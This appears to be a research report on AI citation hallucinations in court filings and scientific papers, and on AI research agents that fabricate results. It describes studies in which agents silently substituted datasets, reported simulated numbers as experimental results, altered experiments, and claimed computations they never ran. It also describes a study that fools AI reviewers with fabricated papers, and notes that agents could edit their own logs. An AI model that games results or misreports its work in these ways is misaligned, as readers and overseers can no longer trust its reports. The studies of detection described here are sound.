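Newer tests suggest that chatbots invent cases less often than the first ones did, though the rate has not fallen steadily. Liu and colleagues took court filings that had contained invented cases, reconstructed 92 prompts that could have produced them, and gave these to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations. Around 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, but the rate rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations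 has roughly a three-in-four chance of containing at least one false citation at a rate of 6.57%, and about a one-in-five chance at 1.23%. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.1.

The errors that remain may be harder to notice. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) describes the legal AI company Harvey's test of AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or relied on real decisions that another court had set aside.

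Lawyers can also be wrong about what their tools do. Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that invented cases had appeared across eight filings. The lawyer who used the AI, which did not check its own citations, said she believed that it did and that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw account.

### Checking citations automatically

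A program can look up every citation in a brief within seconds. The non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its CourtListener database and flags any it can't find. The service would have flagged Varghese, but it can't check whether a real case supports the argument it's cited for.

Liu and colleagues tested how much better a language model performed when it could also search and read. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots could have contaminated them, and planted errors in half. They added 300 model-written descriptions of rulings, most of them wrong. The full set contains 4,499 citations, about a quarter of them faulty.

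The model worked through each excerpt in up to 30 steps. It first listed every citation, quotation and description of a ruling, and marked each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It then looked up each citation on CourtListener. If the case was there, the model opened the opinion and searched it for the quotation or the claimed rule. If not, the model could search the open web. It updated its list after every step.

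With this set-up OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, compared with 58% when it had to judge from the text alone. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, running the newer Opus 4.8 model. The share of errors caught depended heavily on the type:

| Planted error | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation to nothing | A series of law reports that does not exist | 100% | 94% |
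| Wrong name | A real citation under another case's name | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | 53% | 4% |
| Altered quotation | "Exclusions" instead of "carve-outs" | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated ruling | A real case cited for a rule it does not contain | 83% | 66% |

GPT-5 missed fewer errors than Claude Code but raised more false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged were actually wrong, compared with 76% for Claude Code. Both percentages would probably be lower on ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors.

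Many false alarms came from treating a missing record as proof of fabrication. About a tenth of the citations in the original briefs were not on CourtListener, often because they used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. Among 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code 11%. In one excerpt, GPT-5 searched for *Walters v. Benedict College* and got no result, but then found a federal court document on the web that cited the same case, and correctly let the citation stand.

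The poor results on page numbers have a similar cause. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 30% of the excerpts, even though they were short, while the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

The checker found errors that nobody had planted. More than ten citations or quotations in the original briefs contained mistakes by human authors, such as "216 F.3d 659" where the correct volume was 276.

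### Real cases that do not support the point

To decide whether a case supports a sentence in a brief, someone has to read the case and sometimes argue about it, because lawyers often cite cases by analogy. A misused case also looks right, because it tends to cover the same area of law as the claim and use the same vocabulary.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models can catch wrong citations. He took real citations and either swapped in an unrelated case or kept the case and changed only the page number. He then gave 14 model configurations the passage and the text of the cited page or case, and asked whether the citation supported the point. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. Missing page numbers can't explain these failures, because the models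 were given the text of the page. Verma found that they tended to accept a page because it was about the right topic.

Some of those pages may have supported the point. When Verma asked legal analysts to judge a small sample, they agreed with his intended answers 84% to 88% of the time, so even a perfect reader might not score 100%. But the models also differed in how readily they rejected citations. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 4% of valid citations and caught 37% of the wrong pages, while GPT-4o rejected more than a third of valid citations and caught 61% of the wrong pages. Telling the models to check the cited page itself made them catch more errors but also reject more valid citations.

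Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, got much better results from an easier version of the task. They gave models the full text of a New York appeals decision and a one-line claim that the decision supported, contradicted or didn't address. The best models answered correctly up to 97% of the time. Their remaining mistakes included accepting claims with no support, and missing support was harder for them to detect than a contradiction. A reader can find a contradiction on the page, but has to read the whole opinion to be sure that it never mentions something.

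A Delaware dispute over legal fees, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows the same problem when people do the checking. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) recounts how a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee used an AI tool to revise a brief and left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The other side pointed out invented quotations in the brief. The next day the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Brinsa reports that in November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. The cases he cited were real, so a citation lookup would have found them and missed the errors in both versions.

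## Nonexistent references in scientific papers

In September 2025 the journal *PNAS* published a commentary on the ageing brain with a dozen or so references, most of which don't appear in any public database. The two authors had used Microsoft Copilot to produce formatted references from PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in the main US index of biomedical research. They didn't check the output before submitting, according to *谁的锅？* ("Whose Fault Is It?", 李 and 梅, 2026). The journal retracted the commentary nine months after publication and also objected to a figure the authors had made with AI.

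### Three levels of check

Someone checking a reference can ask whether the source exists, whether its details are right, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Checking the details means comparing the authors, title, journal, year and identifier with the published record. As with court cases, a search usually shows whether the source exists, but somebody has to read it to judge whether it supports the sentence.

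It isn't always clear whether a reference is a garbled version of a real source or an invention. Nature (2026) describes a citation that alarmed the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. Its title resembled the title of a preprint (a paper posted online without peer review) he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The citation listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, didn't lead to his preprint. Auditors might disagree about whether to count such a citation as a real paper with wrong details or a paper that doesn't exist.

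The large audits mostly check whether cited sources exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) think it is more common for papers to cite real sources for claims those sources don't make. Reliable ways of detecting these false attributions are still in development.

### Telling inventions from ordinary mistakes

Authors cited nonexistent papers before chatbots. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes one such reference that appears in papers dated 2019 and 2021. Authors also misspell titles and cite reports that no database covers, so failing to find a reference doesn't show that a chatbot invented it.

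Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by not classifying individual references. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. They searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases, allowing for small spelling differences, and found 95.1% of them. After they used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic works and re-extracted titles that had been misread, 1.54% remained unmatched. They then searched Google Scholar for those.

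The share of references that failed every search was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues took the earlier level as the normal rate of error and counted only the excess as hallucinated. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references had failed in 2021 and 14 in 2025, they would have counted four in every 1,000 as hallucinated in 2025, without knowing which ones.

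By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in these archives in 2025.

The estimate would also include the effect of any other change after 2022, such as databases taking longer to index new work. But papers whose wording shows more signs of AI assistance also have more unmatched references, so chatbots are very likely the main cause. The estimate may be too low. It is based only on titles, so it misses references that pair a real title with invented authors. It also misses an invented paper if Google Scholar shows several papers citing its title consistently, which can happen when enough authors copy the reference from one another.

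### Why the audits disagree

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University became interested in the problem after an AI tool inserted a false reference into a commentary he was polishing. He had checked the citations and missed it, but the journal's editor questioned it, he told 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI Causing a Crisis in Biomedical Research?"). Topaz and colleagues then audited nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and published the results as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

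These rates are much lower than Zhao's. HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025. The team checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated, about a twentieth of Zhao's figure for the same archive.

Much of the gap probably exists because the audit left out references without PubMed IDs, a restriction that Practical Neurology mentions. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed ID, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if the reference carried a wrong ID. Topaz puts the system's accuracy at 91%, based on a human review of how many flagged references really were fabricated. The review didn't measure how many fabrications the system missed.

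Computer science conferences have higher rates. For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built RefChecker, which looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't resolve. They counted only references to works that don't exist or with substantially wrong author lists, and ignored wrong years and venues. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had at least two such references. The share was similar at USENIX Security, a security conference.

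The AI-detection company GPTZero found far fewer when it scanned 4,841 papers from the same year's NeurIPS. It listed 100 hallucinated references in 53 papers, or about one paper in ninety. GPTZero's staff confirmed each one by hand, and The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes the total as a minimum. RefChecker's cases are only "likely" hallucinations and may include false alarms, so the true rate for NeurIPS is probably between GPTZero's and RefChecker's.

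Two other counts are closer to GPTZero's. *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid citations in 1.07% of 56,381 AI and security papers from 2020 to 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found hallucinated citations in nearly 300 of 17,842 papers (about 1.7%) from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025.

All these figures reflect older chatbots. Topaz notes that biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers published in early 2026 were prepared with the tools of 2025. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More"), describes a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. The rate of invented references in new manuscripts may already be falling.

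### From one reference in a thousand to one paper in twenty

A rate that looks negligible per reference can affect many papers. If 0.1% of references are false and a paper has 50, the chance that all 50 are real is 0.999 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 95.1%. The share of papers with at least one false reference is therefore

1 − (0.999)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

This assumes that false references are scattered at random. A thousand such papers would contain about 50 false references, and if these came in groups of five, only ten papers (1%) would have any.

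Truly fabricated references cluster in a few papers. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 13 among about 9,000 references in 50 surveys of research on language models. If the 13 had been distributed at random, they would have appeared in about 11 of the surveys. They appeared in only four, and two of those contained 11 of the 13.

The clustering seems milder in larger samples. Of the 53 NeurIPS papers on GPTZero's list, 49 had only one or two hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers where at most a tenth of the references were unmatched. In one extreme case, a cancer paper in Topaz's audit had 18 fabricated references out of 30, but the typical affected paper has one or two among dozens of real ones.

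### How they got past moderators and reviewers

Moderators on arXiv screen submissions but don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts the moderators had rejected and found that the excess rate of nonexistent references was 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate among accepted papers. The moderators were therefore turning away some of the worst cases, but they accepted so many papers that an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references still got through.

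Journals caught few of the hallucinated references that reached them. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Corrections after publication are also rare. At the time of the audit by Topaz's team, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified the 100 hallucinated references GPTZero found in NeurIPS papers, to explain why reviewers missed them. Sixty-six were complete inventions, and 27 mixed real and false details, for example by crediting real researchers with a paper they didn't write. Thirty-three had a misused identifier, typically a working link to a different paper, as a main or secondary feature. Ansari argues that busy reviewers rely on quick checks, such as whether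 the title suits the field, the link works and the names are familiar, and that these references were likely to pass. Zhao's data offer some support. When the names on a hallucinated reference matched real researchers, those researchers had about 69% more publications than the people credited on comparable real references.

A simpler explanation is that most reviewers never checked the references. Two of the 100 references contained obvious placeholders, including an author called "Firstname Lastname", even though three to five experts had reviewed each paper. In the *GhostCite* survey of 97 researchers, 76.7% of the reviewers said they didn't thoroughly check references. Reviewers also have more to read. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to GPTZero.

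### Screening tools and their false alarms

Software can do the checking that reviewers skip. One RefChecker scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper. The main difficulty is that even an accurate tool raises mostly false alarms, because nearly all references are real.

The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports an accuracy of 97.2% for a tool called CiteAudit. If the tool does equally well on real and invented references, and one reference in 1,000 is invented, then out of 100,000 references it would flag 97 of the 100 invented ones and about 2,800 real ones. Only about 3% of its flags would be right. The Decoder also reports that general-purpose commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of all legitimate citations.

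The first version of İlter's audit, published in January 2026, wrongly reported that 17% of the citations in the same 50 surveys led nowhere. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter repeated the work using the surveys' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, and the fabrication rate fell to 0.14%. None of the 939 citations flagged in the first version matched a fabricated reference. The PDF software had joined identifiers to the text that followed them and treated fragments of tables as citations. It had also extracted nothing from 16 of the surveys, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

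Other checks have produced similar false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as hallucinated. The librarian Aaron Tay used a checker on 100 references from two AI tools that search real academic papers. It flagged seven as especially suspicious, but all seven referred to real works and had faults such as a missing DOI or an altered title.

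Tools also accept false references. Two of İlter's fabricated references had invented authors and altered titles but carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so a tool that checked only the number would have passed them. İlter recommends that tools show their evidence instead of just reporting pass or fail, and that they distinguish sources they couldn't find from those they couldn't check.

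### What conferences, journals and arXiv do now

Several venues now combine software with human checks. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, ran an automated check on the final versions of papers accepted for 2026, and senior organisers reviewed every flagged citation. They confirmed nonexistent references in more than 100 papers and rejected all of those papers, according to ACL (2026). The papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

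GPTZero's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that ICLR, another large AI conference, has hired the company to screen future submissions during peer review. In an earlier scan of 300 ICLR submissions, GPTZero had found an invented reference in a paper with an average reviewer rating of 8. 李 and 梅 report that the *Science* journals also check references automatically, and that their spokesperson said they had not found any false ones in their published papers.

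arXiv relies more on punishment. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Hallucinated references count as evidence, and so do chatbot remarks left in the text. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers and also takes complaints from readers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. After the year is up they can ask to return, though arXiv may require their next few papers to pass peer review elsewhere first.

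The Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* gives one reaction. Requiring incontrovertible evidence will let some offenders go unpunished, because a reference with a slightly wrong title could be an honest mistake. But the tools raise so many false alarms that a lower standard would put innocent authors at risk of a year's ban.

### Does a false reference discredit the paper?

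After GPTZero published its NeurIPS findings, the conference's board said that the content of the affected papers was "not necessarily invalidated". This is true in the sense that a team's measurement of its new model's accuracy is no less accurate if the paper also cites a survey that nobody wrote. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) objects that authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so a hallucinated reference is as serious as a hallucinated experimental result, even if the rest of the paper is sound.

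This seems too strong for a passing mention in an introduction, but it is right when a claim depends on the source. A doctor who reads that earlier trials found a dose safe needs those trials to exist. Review articles consist largely of claims like this. Topaz found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 reviews, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers.

Dietterich justified the arXiv ban by writing that if authors clearly didn't check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted by 404 Media). A hallucinated reference shows that nobody checked the final entry against its source, but not that the authors were careless about everything else or hadn't read the literature. The *PNAS* commentary's authors may have read every paper on their list before Copilot garbled it.

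Some evidence suggests that hallucinated references accompany other carelessness. The manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, usually for other reasons, had more hallucinated references, and the two surveys with the most fabrications in İlter's audit also had many other faulty references. But these audits checked only reference lists, not whether the papers' results were right. Until someone tries to reproduce the results of papers with and without hallucinated references, such a reference is weak evidence that a paper's findings are false, though it is a good reason to ask the authors for their data and code.

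## AI research agents that fabricate results

Data and code matter even more when an AI system has done the research as well as the writing. Such a system can invent a measurement as easily as a reference, and readers may not be able to tell from the finished paper. But the system can also keep an execution log of the programs it ran and their output, which a reviewer can compare with the paper.

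### From a prompt to a paper

An end-to-end research agent uses language models to carry out a research project with little or no human help. Most of these agents work on machine learning, where an experiment needs only a computer. The user describes a task, such as getting more answers right on a set of 500 maths problems. The agent proposes a hypothesis, plans an experiment, writes the code and runs it. If the code crashes, the agent edits it and tries again. It usually makes several attempts, and an internal scoring step picks the one to develop or report. A language model then writes the paper.

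Some papers written by AI research agents have passed peer review. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists acceptances in 2025 at ICLR workshops and the main ACL conference, though people had helped with some of the papers. The three researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four bad research practices: picking easy benchmarks (standard test sets), training on the test data, reporting only the more flattering measure, and reporting only the best of many attempts.

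### How the Carnegie Mellon tests worked

All four tests used a puzzle that Luo and colleagues invented, so no model could have seen the answers on the internet. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule sorts the rows into "accept" and "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The agent must develop a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new rows.

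For the benchmark test, the researchers made 20 versions of the puzzle at five levels of difficulty, from very easy to very hard. They gave the versions meaningless names and asked each agent to choose four. The agent also saw the best previous score on each version, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, although the researchers shuffled the list every time. Random choice would select those four about once in 4,845 runs. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy versions. The easiest level accounted for 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when the researchers hid the previous scores.

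To catch agents training on the test data, the researchers flipped some of the labels. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a program that has learned the true rule perfectly will score only about 80%, and a much higher score suggests that it was trained on the test data. The researchers ran each system 20 times, half with 20% of the labels flipped and half with 30%. Agent Laboratory exceeded the theoretical maximum once, by one percentage point. The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four runs.

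The code showed that both systems had changed the data rather than looked at the test answers. In its one high-scoring run, Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset. In another run, it made up its own dataset and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. Neither run's paper mentioned the change. The AI Scientist v2 cut down the data or generated its own in five runs, and its papers sometimes left that out too. An agent can easily score 100% on examples it generated itself if none of them are mislabeled.

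To test which measures agents report, Luo and colleagues gave them two equally valid ways to score their programs. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. The researchers chose which test labels to flip so that one measure came out lower than the other. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of its 40 runs and neither in 16, using some other measure instead. The researchers call these choices arbitrary and found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

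The worst results came from the scoring step used to choose which attempt to report. Machine-learning researchers normally compare methods on one dataset and use a separate test set only once, at the end. If they choose the best method by its test score, luck inflates the result. Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each on a different set of 100 examples. The highest of the five scores will be about 75% on average.

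The researchers took five finished attempts from each of 20 projects and had each system's scoring step choose one. Within each project, the attempts ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training results had the worst test result, and ran the selection again. A scoring step that did not use test scores would have chosen as before. Agent Laboratory chose the attempt with the best training results in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82% to 31.5%, and the share of trials in which it chose the attempt with the worst training results rose from zero to 49%. In both systems the scoring step has access to the test scores, so hiding them would be an obvious fix.

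### The reports of May 2026

On May 6, 2026, *Science* reported on a talk that Shah gave at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver. He said that both systems had made up data and engaged in p-hacking, which means running an experiment many times and reporting only the best outcome. The team had already posted these results as a preprint, according to the extract of the article on Library Learning Space (2026), which names the same two systems. The made-up data are the replacement datasets from the label test, and the p-hacking is the scoring step's bias toward high test scores.

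Some accounts include claims that the paper doesn't support. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. Kasirzadeh told Schmidt Sciences' *When Machines Learn to Imitate Science* (2025) that the systems invented data "simply to make performance look stronger than it was". The tests don't establish that motive, and the only log entry with a stated reason concerns speed. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (2025), Kasirzadeh also said that the systems peek at test data, but the paper's tests for this found no evidence of it.

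Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously", NDTV reports. He added that such systems already come with warnings that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind The AI Scientist, said his team does not advise people to publish the system's output as is. That leaves users to check the output, and Shah's team needed a lot of detective work to find the problems.

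### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues also measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing the logs and code. For each of the four bad practices, they assembled 200 projects, half with the practice and half without. If the agents had rarely or never engaged in a practice, the researchers planted it, editing the code and logs to match. An AI reviewer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looked for the practice in each project, once with only the paper and once with the paper, logs and code.

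| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.75 |

(The F1 score combines the share of flawed projects caught with the share of flags that are right. A perfect reviewer would score 1.)

With only the paper, the reviewer was about as accurate as chance. Adding other material, including the code, helped most in detecting training on test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. This is probably because the code shows which data went into training, while the paper usually contains only a claim that the split was proper.

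Like the citation checkers, a reviewer this accurate would raise mostly false alarms if flawed projects were rare. If one project in ten had a given problem, only about 22% of the reviewer's flags would be right. That is enough to decide which projects a person should look at first, but not to reject papers. The test was easier than real reviewing in one respect, because the instructions specified which problem to look for.

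Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of any research that an AI system did on its own. But the researchers could plant flaws by editing log files, and an agent that can write to its own log could remove flaws the same way. If separate software recorded the log where the agent couldn't edit it, the log would be much closer to an independent check.

### Checking each number against the code

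Chen, Zhao and colleagues automated a more detailed comparison in *FABSCORE*. Their system, FabScore, lists a paper's figures and every number in its tables and results sections. For each of these claims, a coding agent reads any stored results and the program that supposedly produced the claim. If that isn't enough to judge the claim, the agent runs the program. FabScore then marks the claim as verified, unverifiable or fabricated. It divides fabrications into three types, depending on whether the mismatch is in the data, the experimental procedure or the reported result.

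Chen and colleagues used FabScore to check 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers. The papers came from three automated systems (the original AI Scientist of 2024, MLR-Agent of 2025 and FARS of 2026) and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. FabScore verified half of the claims, marked 21.2% as fabricated and could not settle the other 28.8%.

| Source | Claims verified | Claims unverifiable | Claims fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
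|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

One Agents4Science paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5 points, which it defined as the share of trials in which the program reached its goal. But the code produced this rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, without counting any trials. Another submission presented its scores as results on real datasets, but according to a comment in its code, the data were synthetic, "for demonstration".

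FabScore counts any mismatch between a paper and its code as fabrication, including bugs and wrongly implemented formulas, which are errors rather than inventions. The clearest inventions are simulated or fixed values that replace part of an experiment, and mock data that replaces real data. Together these make up about 40% of the flagged claims, or roughly 8% of all claims.

In 206 of the flagged claims, the data and procedure matched the paper but the reported number was wrong. About 86% of these numbers contradicted an existing log or results file, so a person with the files could have caught them by reading. Only 10% came to light by running the code again.

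Six AI researchers reviewed the 144 fabrications that FabScore had flagged in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%. They didn't look for fabrications it had missed, and there were probably many. That version of FabScore used Anthropic's Claude Code. A version using OpenAI's Codex flagged 337 fabrications in the same papers, and the reviewers confirmed 270. The overall rate of 21.2% comes from the Claude Code version, so it may be too low by FabScore's own definition. The accepted Agents4Science papers may also look better than they are, because more than two thirds of their claims could not be settled either way.

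### Code that runs but does not test the claim

A reported number can match the program's output even when the program ran the wrong experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, looked for this problem in agents that try to reproduce published machine-learning papers. If a program runs out of memory on images 256 pixels wide, an agent may shrink them to 64 pixels. The program then finishes and outputs a plausible accuracy, but for a different experiment. Agents also shorten the training, or replace a component that should generate answers with a lookup table that already contains them. Sometimes they run a method at too small a scale for its advantage to appear, then conclude that the method doesn't work.

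Yu and colleagues call these silent changes "methodological hallucinations". They argue that a valid reproduction must contain the paper's actual method, keep the data, training and comparison methods relevant to the original, test the central claim at a scale the computer can handle, and produce evidence for or against it. A program can finish without an error message even if it meets none of these requirements.

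Their system, ABE-Ralph, writes down the requirements before the agent starts, including the necessary components, the minimum amount of data and the measures to report. If memory runs out, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them. Afterwards the system makes three checks, and a reproduction has to pass all of them:

- The result must be close to the published one, and the method must beat (or lose to) the comparison method as it did in the original paper.
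- The code and logs must fit the paper's hypothesis, which is meant to catch shortcuts such as fixed values.
- The program's structure must contain the required parts, so an agent can't quietly swap a neural network for an empty placeholder.

Across 30 reproduction runs in 12 areas of machine learning, the system had a "robust execution rate" of 93%. That rate measures whether experiments run, not what share of the shortcuts the checks catch. The first check also fails an honest reproduction if the original paper was wrong, because their results will disagree. For a paper that may contain false results, it would be better to drop that check and keep the other two.

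### AI reviewers as checkers

Running someone's code takes time and computing power, so conferences with too many submissions may prefer to have AI models read the papers. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily such reviewers can be fooled. The researchers had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that nobody had run, using tricks such as claiming extraordinary improvements or adding very precise statistics. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers. The researchers set the acceptance threshold to match ICLR's 2025 acceptance rate of 32% as closely as they could. At that threshold, the AI panel accepted 67% of the fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements, and at a slightly lower threshold it accepted 82% of them.

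The abstract by Jiang and colleagues gives a maximum acceptance rate of 18% in the ACL 2026 proceedings, but 82% in the preprint. The lower figure conflicts with the preprint's main table, in which the panel accepted at least 32% of every type of fabricated paper, though it does equal the share of papers the panel rejected in the 82% case. The preprint's figures are the ones backed by detailed results, but anyone citing the study should mention the conflict.

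The reviewers often noticed that something was wrong but did not always act on it. At least one of the three raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the trick. When o3 raised one, it still scored the paper high enough for acceptance in 26% to 52% of cases. The researchers also told the models to check explicitly for fabrication. On a mixture of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share with a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. When the models had to say whether each paper was fabricated, they were right 45% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that conferences using AI reviewers should not accept a paper with an integrity concern unless a senior reviewer overrides the concern.

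*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) compared automatic reviews of papers with and without flaws in their logic, and found that the flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. Chen and colleagues found that AI reviewers of the Agents4Science papers missed more than 85% of the fabrications that FabScore detected. They attributed this to the reviewers mostly reading the text and not examining the code.

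*TAB-AUDIT* (2026), by contrast, reports high detection rates and few false alarms for a program that looks only at a paper's tables. The program uses a language model to measure how well the numbers fit the text around them. But it was built to recognise tables that an AI system invented, and it can't tell whether a normal-looking table matches the experiment. *TAB-AUDIT* proposes using it to choose papers for manual review.

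A reviewer also has to judge whether research is worth doing, and models seem to be weak at that too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs. Another human expert would agree on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten points, so 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions.

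A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also covers proposals rather than finished papers, so it provides little evidence about detecting fabricated results.

### Older agents and newer ones

Much of this evidence comes from systems that are now old. Luo and colleagues ran The AI Scientist v2 with OpenAI's o3-mini writing its code, and all three reviewer models in *BadScientist* date from the first half of 2025. Stronger models might follow instructions more closely or be harder to fool, so failure rates from 2025 may no longer hold.

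The FabScore results for FARS are encouraging, with only 0.4% of its claims marked as fabricated and none in 27 of its 30 papers. Better models may not be the whole explanation. The original AI Scientist had far fewer fabricated claims than MLR-Agent, which came a year later, possibly because AI Scientist edited an existing program while MLR-Agent had to write one from scratch. *FARS* (2026) says that current automated reviewers are not designed to detect fabricated content. The project instead uses human experts and an audit of each paper's code and other files.

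Recent models still sometimes report work they didn't do. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched the stored answers of eight model set-ups for statements that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result, and found 26 suspicious answers. Two experts compared the most serious ones with the code that had run, and confirmed that in ten of them the reported run was invented. The true number may be higher, because the search looked only for certain wordings and left out the models' reasoning. Ten cases can't show how common the behaviour is.

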